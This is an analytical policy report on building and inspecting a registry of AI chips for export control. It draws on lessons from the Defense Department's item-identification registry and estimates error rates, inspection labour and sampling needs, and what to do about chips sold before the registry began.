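In 2003 the Department of Defense began giving individual items a unique number, marked on the item as a small square barcode. The numbers go into a central database, the Item Unique Identification Registry. GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2012) reports that contractors had registered more than 11.5 million items by January 2012. The registry also listed about 4.9 million "legacy" items, which the department owned before it introduced the numbers.

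The registry was large, but officials did not know how much of the department's property it covered. The services and the Defense Logistics Agency estimated that about 122 million legacy items needed a mark, including 60.6 million reported by the Navy, while a departmental task force put the total at about 60 million.

The number of marked items was uncertain too. The services reported marking 2.7 million legacy items, but the registry listed 4.9 million. One possible reason was that staff could register a "virtual" number before anyone labelled the item. A registered item therefore might not have a barcode to scan. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 8320.04* (2024) no longer authorises virtual numbers.

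Some contractors also delivered items with faulty barcodes. Army and Marine Corps officials told GAO that verifying the missing or incorrect data in one barcode took 10 to 15 minutes on average, and sometimes much longer. The department had no systematic way to find such faults. Under the 2024 rules, its components must check the quality of new barcodes but may check a sample instead of every item.

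According to the 2024 instruction, a serial number does not identify an item uniquely, even when combined with the government's stock number for that type of item. The department therefore combines the manufacturer's code, the original part number and the serial number. A chip registry would need a similar combination, since two manufacturers could use the same serial number.

The Department of Defense's item registry tracks less than a chip registry would have to. *Item Unique Identification*, a department fact sheet, describes the registry's entries as an item's "pedigree" or "birth record", although they also include some custody information. The department requires contractors to report changes in the custody of government property they hold when their contracts include the relevant clause. The military services do most of their day-to-day tracking in other systems. A chip registry would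 have to record every sale and would need far more updates per item.

The task force expected the unique numbers to save the department $3 billion to $5 billion a year, almost entirely through better maintenance, with little from property accountability. GAO doubted even the maintenance savings, because the task force had extrapolated from five case studies, none of which used this kind of barcode. Owners of AI chips may likewise see little commercial benefit in a registry, and so have little reason to keep their entries accurate.

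### Storing records and keeping them correct

If each chip needs ten one-kilobyte entries over its life, covering its manufacture, sales, repairs and disposal, the records for 20 million chips would take up 200 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Protecting the database from spies would cost more than storing it. Registering chips when they are made should also be fairly simple, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them.

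Correcting the records would take more effort. A registry of ten million chips with an error rate of 0.1% would have 10,000 mismatches to resolve. At the 10 to 15 minutes that the military needed for a faulty barcode, this would take 1,700 to 2,500 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Finding out whether a reseller in another country had mistyped a number or sold the chip could take much longer. If each case took eight hours, 10,000 cases would keep 40 people busy for a year, assuming each works 2,000 hours.

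An error rate of 0.1% is an assumption, and may be optimistic for records that people type by hand. Wrong inventory dates were far more common than that in the database of weapons sent to Ukraine. Errors can also accumulate as a chip changes hands. If four companies in turn enter each chip's details, each with a 0.1% error rate, and nobody corrects the mistakes, about 0.4% of chips will have a faulty record, or 40,000 out of ten million.

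Scanners and check digits would prevent many of these errors. A check digit is an extra digit that a computer calculates from the others. If someone mistypes one digit, the check digit no longer matches and the computer can reject the entry immediately. This could have caught the repair firm's single wrong digit that led the Navy to write off a shipment.

Repairs could cause many more mismatches than typing errors do. At the 5% annual failure rate CNAS estimates, 500,000 chips in a registry of ten million would fail each year. If owners replaced them all, they would have to record the removal of each failed chip and the arrival of its replacement, or a million changes in total.

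The registry is out of date until owners report changes. If chips fail at an even rate through the year and owners report failures annually, the registry will wrongly list an average of 250,000 failed chips as in use. Monthly reports would reduce the average to about 21,000, which is still twice the number of mismatches from a 0.1% error rate. The Navy's requirement to report destroyed equipment at least monthly would therefore be sensible to copy, although software could report changes more often.

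### Chips, servers and racks

The number of items in a registry also depends on what counts as an item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from Nvidia, whose chief executive said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. He was counting dies, the individual pieces of silicon. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, so Nvidia had shipped three million of what most buyers would call chips. A government that added one company's count of dies to another's count of packages would get a meaningless total.

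Owners install chips in larger units, which are easier to count. Many H100s are in eight-chip servers, and most Blackwell chips are in 72-chip racks. The table shows how long inspection would take for each kind of unit if it held all ten million chips and an inspector spent 2.5 minutes checking each unit.

| Unit | Number of units | Staff-hours | What the count could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 10 million | 417,000 | Very little, if the inspector can read every number |
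| Eight-chip server | 1.25 million | 52,000 | Chips taken out of a server |
| 72-chip rack | 139,000 | 5,800 | Chips or whole servers taken out of a rack |

Counting racks takes about 1% of the time needed to count individual chips, but a smuggler could leave a rack in place and empty it. The Defense Department's registry records which parts ("children") are inside which larger item (the "parent"). A chip registry could do the same, letting an inspector identify a rack from its label and look up the 72 chips that should be inside.

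Each additional level of detail in a registry requires more updates. For example, moving a working chip between servers in the same building requires an update only if the registry records the server. The Navy also had difficulty tracking parts inside larger items, and left them out of its 2011 estimate because of limitations in its computer systems and the time required.

The chip is probably the best permanent unit for the registry, with the server and rack recorded as its current location. A server can remain in use for years while technicians replace most of the valuable chips inside, so its serial number is a poor guide to what it contains. The Defense Department similarly keeps an item's original identifier through every modification and allows the current part number to be recorded separately.

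### The labour of a full count

The Navy's repair shops spent about one to two and a half minutes of staff time counting each item. At those rates, counting ten million chips would take 167,000 to 417,000 hours, or 83 to 208 people working full-time for a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labour would cost $17 million to $42 million. Epoch AI reports figures from Nvidia that imply an average price of about $25,000 for its H100 and H200 chips, so the count would cost about as much as 700 to 1,700 of them.

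An industry that sells millions of chips a year could afford this count, but it is far beyond BIS's current capacity. The bureau's 11 export control officers abroad would need about 8 to 19 years to finish it if they did nothing else. Counting only the 3.6 million chips outside the United States and China would take them three to seven years.

Checks may also take longer in a data center than in the repair shops. Cooling equipment can cover a working chip, so an inspector may have to stop the server and open it to read the chip's serial number. If this took an hour for each eight-chip server, checking ten million chips would take 1.25 million hours, or a year's work for 625 people. Software could read the numbers in seconds, but inspectors would have to trust the owner's computers unless each chip signed its reply.

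Counting AI chips would take less staff time per chip where they are concentrated in large data centers. If an inspection team spends 16 staff-hours on travel and security procedures for each visit, that adds about one second per chip at a site with 50,000 chips and 19 minutes per chip at a site with 50. Navy staff in Norfolk had a similar problem with their scattered units.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies already have staff and software to manage their equipment. If they also owned 71% of the chips, agreements with these five companies could cover about seven million of the ten million in the registry.

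The remaining 2.9 million would take much more work to check. Their owners include large AI developers and cloud companies, but also many smaller organisations. If the average site had 500 chips, there would be 5,800 sites, and travel and security procedures alone would take 93,000 staff-hours. BIS made about 1,400 end-use checks of all kinds in fiscal 2024. At that rate, it would need more than four years to visit every site once. The owners who most need inspecting are probably also harder to inspect than the five giants, because smugglers are more likely to be among the little-known resellers and shell companies.

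### Sampling

Inspectors can save most of this labour by checking a random sample. Suppose a site has *N* registered chips and *d* of them are missing. If inspectors choose *n* chips at random, the chance that all the missing ones escape the sample is about

(1 − *n* / (*N* − (*d* − 1)/2))ᵈ.

To have a probability *p* of selecting at least one missing chip, the inspectors need this chance to be no more than 1 − *p*. Solving for *n* gives

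*n* ≈ (1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*d*)) × (*N* − (*d* − 1)/2).

CNAS's simpler formula works well when the sample is a small part of the registry, but not for finding a single missing item. Finding one missing chip among 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 inspections under that formula, three times the number of chips. The formula above accounts for inspectors not checking the same chip twice.

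The next table gives the sample needed for 95% confidence at a site with 10,000 registered chips, again assuming 2.5 minutes per chip.

| Missing chips | Chips to check | Staff-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 396 |
| 10 | 2,588 | 108 |
| 100 | 294 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 1 |

Inspectors could detect the loss of 1% of the chips by checking a sample, which would take a day or two. A sample of about the same size would detect a 1% loss from a registry of millions. To be confident of noticing the loss of a single chip, inspectors would have to check almost every chip.

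But a single sample of the whole registry would not show which sites were missing chips. If the ten million chips were spread evenly over 1,000 sites, inspectors would need to check 294 chips at each site to have a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss there. The counting would take about 12,000 hours, and the visits, at 16 hours each, would take another 16,000. That is a year's work for 14 people, compared with more than 200 for a full count at the same speed. The staffing depends heavily on how long it takes to read a chip's number. If inspectors had to spend an hour opening a server for each chip in the sample, the counting alone would require about 150 people.

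Inspectors should select individual chips rather than whole racks. The 10,000 chips at one of these sites would fill 139 racks of 72. A smuggler who wanted about 100 chips might take two complete racks, and inspectors would have to check 108 racks to have a 95% chance of choosing at least one of the two. But they could count all 139 racks in six hours, so it would make sense to count every rack and then look inside a random selection for missing chips.

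The formula also assumes that the registry is correct. If 0.1% of a site's records are wrong but no chips have been taken, a sample of 294 has about a one in four chance of including at least one mismatch. The chance is almost the same if the records are perfect but someone has taken ten of the site's 10,000 chips, so inspectors could not tell the two cases apart without investigating each mismatch. A 1% loss would stand out more clearly, because an average sample would contain about three missing chips. Better records would therefore let inspectors detect smaller thefts and spend less time on false alarms.

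A smuggler might try to stay below this threshold by taking ten chips from each of the 1,000 sites, but inspectors would still find at least one missing chip at about 260 of them. The smuggler would also need accomplices at hundreds of companies, so this is an unlikely way to obtain 10,000 chips.

Failing to detect a few small thefts may be acceptable for chips, since one chip adds very little to a large computing cluster, but not for keys. A sample of 294 of 10,000 keys would have only about a 3% chance of including a particular missing key. Even a complete inventory would not reveal copies like those John Walker sold.

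Encryption devices are somewhere in between, since an enemy may need only one to study the design. The lighter rules for cryptographic high value products suggest the government considers occasional losses of certain designs less serious. Sampling would suit AI chips better than it would suit most COMSEC equipment, provided catching large-scale smuggling is enough.

### Chips sold before the registry began

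Smugglers could avoid the registry by using chips that were on the market before it opened. Chip designers had shipped about 11.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. The Chip Security Act might not lead to final rules until December 2027. If companies sell eight million chips a year in 2026 and 2027, they will have delivered about 36 million in total by then.

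Chips sold before the registry began will gradually wear out or become obsolete. Epoch AI considers a working life of three to six years likely, so some chips sold in late 2027 might run until 2033. But they should become less important long before then, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the older chips would make up 40% of all the computing power sold to date one year after the registry began, 16% after two years and 6% after three. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the share after three years would be about 12%.

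Older chips also become less useful for training the most advanced models. Among major designs since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The chips can still run models after that, and someone with enough of them could do large training runs, though less efficiently.

Governments could also ask owners to register the chips they already have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests first using owners' declarations and physical inspections to establish where chips are, then monitoring them to make sure they stay there. The large cloud companies could probably supply their inventories quickly. Smaller owners might not know about the requirement, and dishonest ones would have a reason to leave some chips out.

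The Defense Department's experience with older property is discouraging. In 2004 it ordered its components to mark legacy items, but by October 2011 they had reported marking between 2% and 5% of them, depending on the estimate of the total. The Navy described "pockets of compliance", while the Defense Logistics Agency had marked nothing and had no plans to start. Under the department's 2024 instruction, adding older items to the central registry is optional.

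Registering older AI chips should be easier in some ways. The department had to attach labels to many of its items, whereas chip manufacturers already use serial numbers. Nvidia and other suppliers could list the first buyers from their sales records, although those buyers may have since resold the chips.

Manufacturers' records could also prevent smugglers from passing off new chips as old ones. The owner of an unregistered accelerator might tell an inspector that they bought it before the registry opened, but the manufacturer could use the serial number to look up when it made the chip. An old chip that had changed hands several times before the registry opened might still be impossible to trace.
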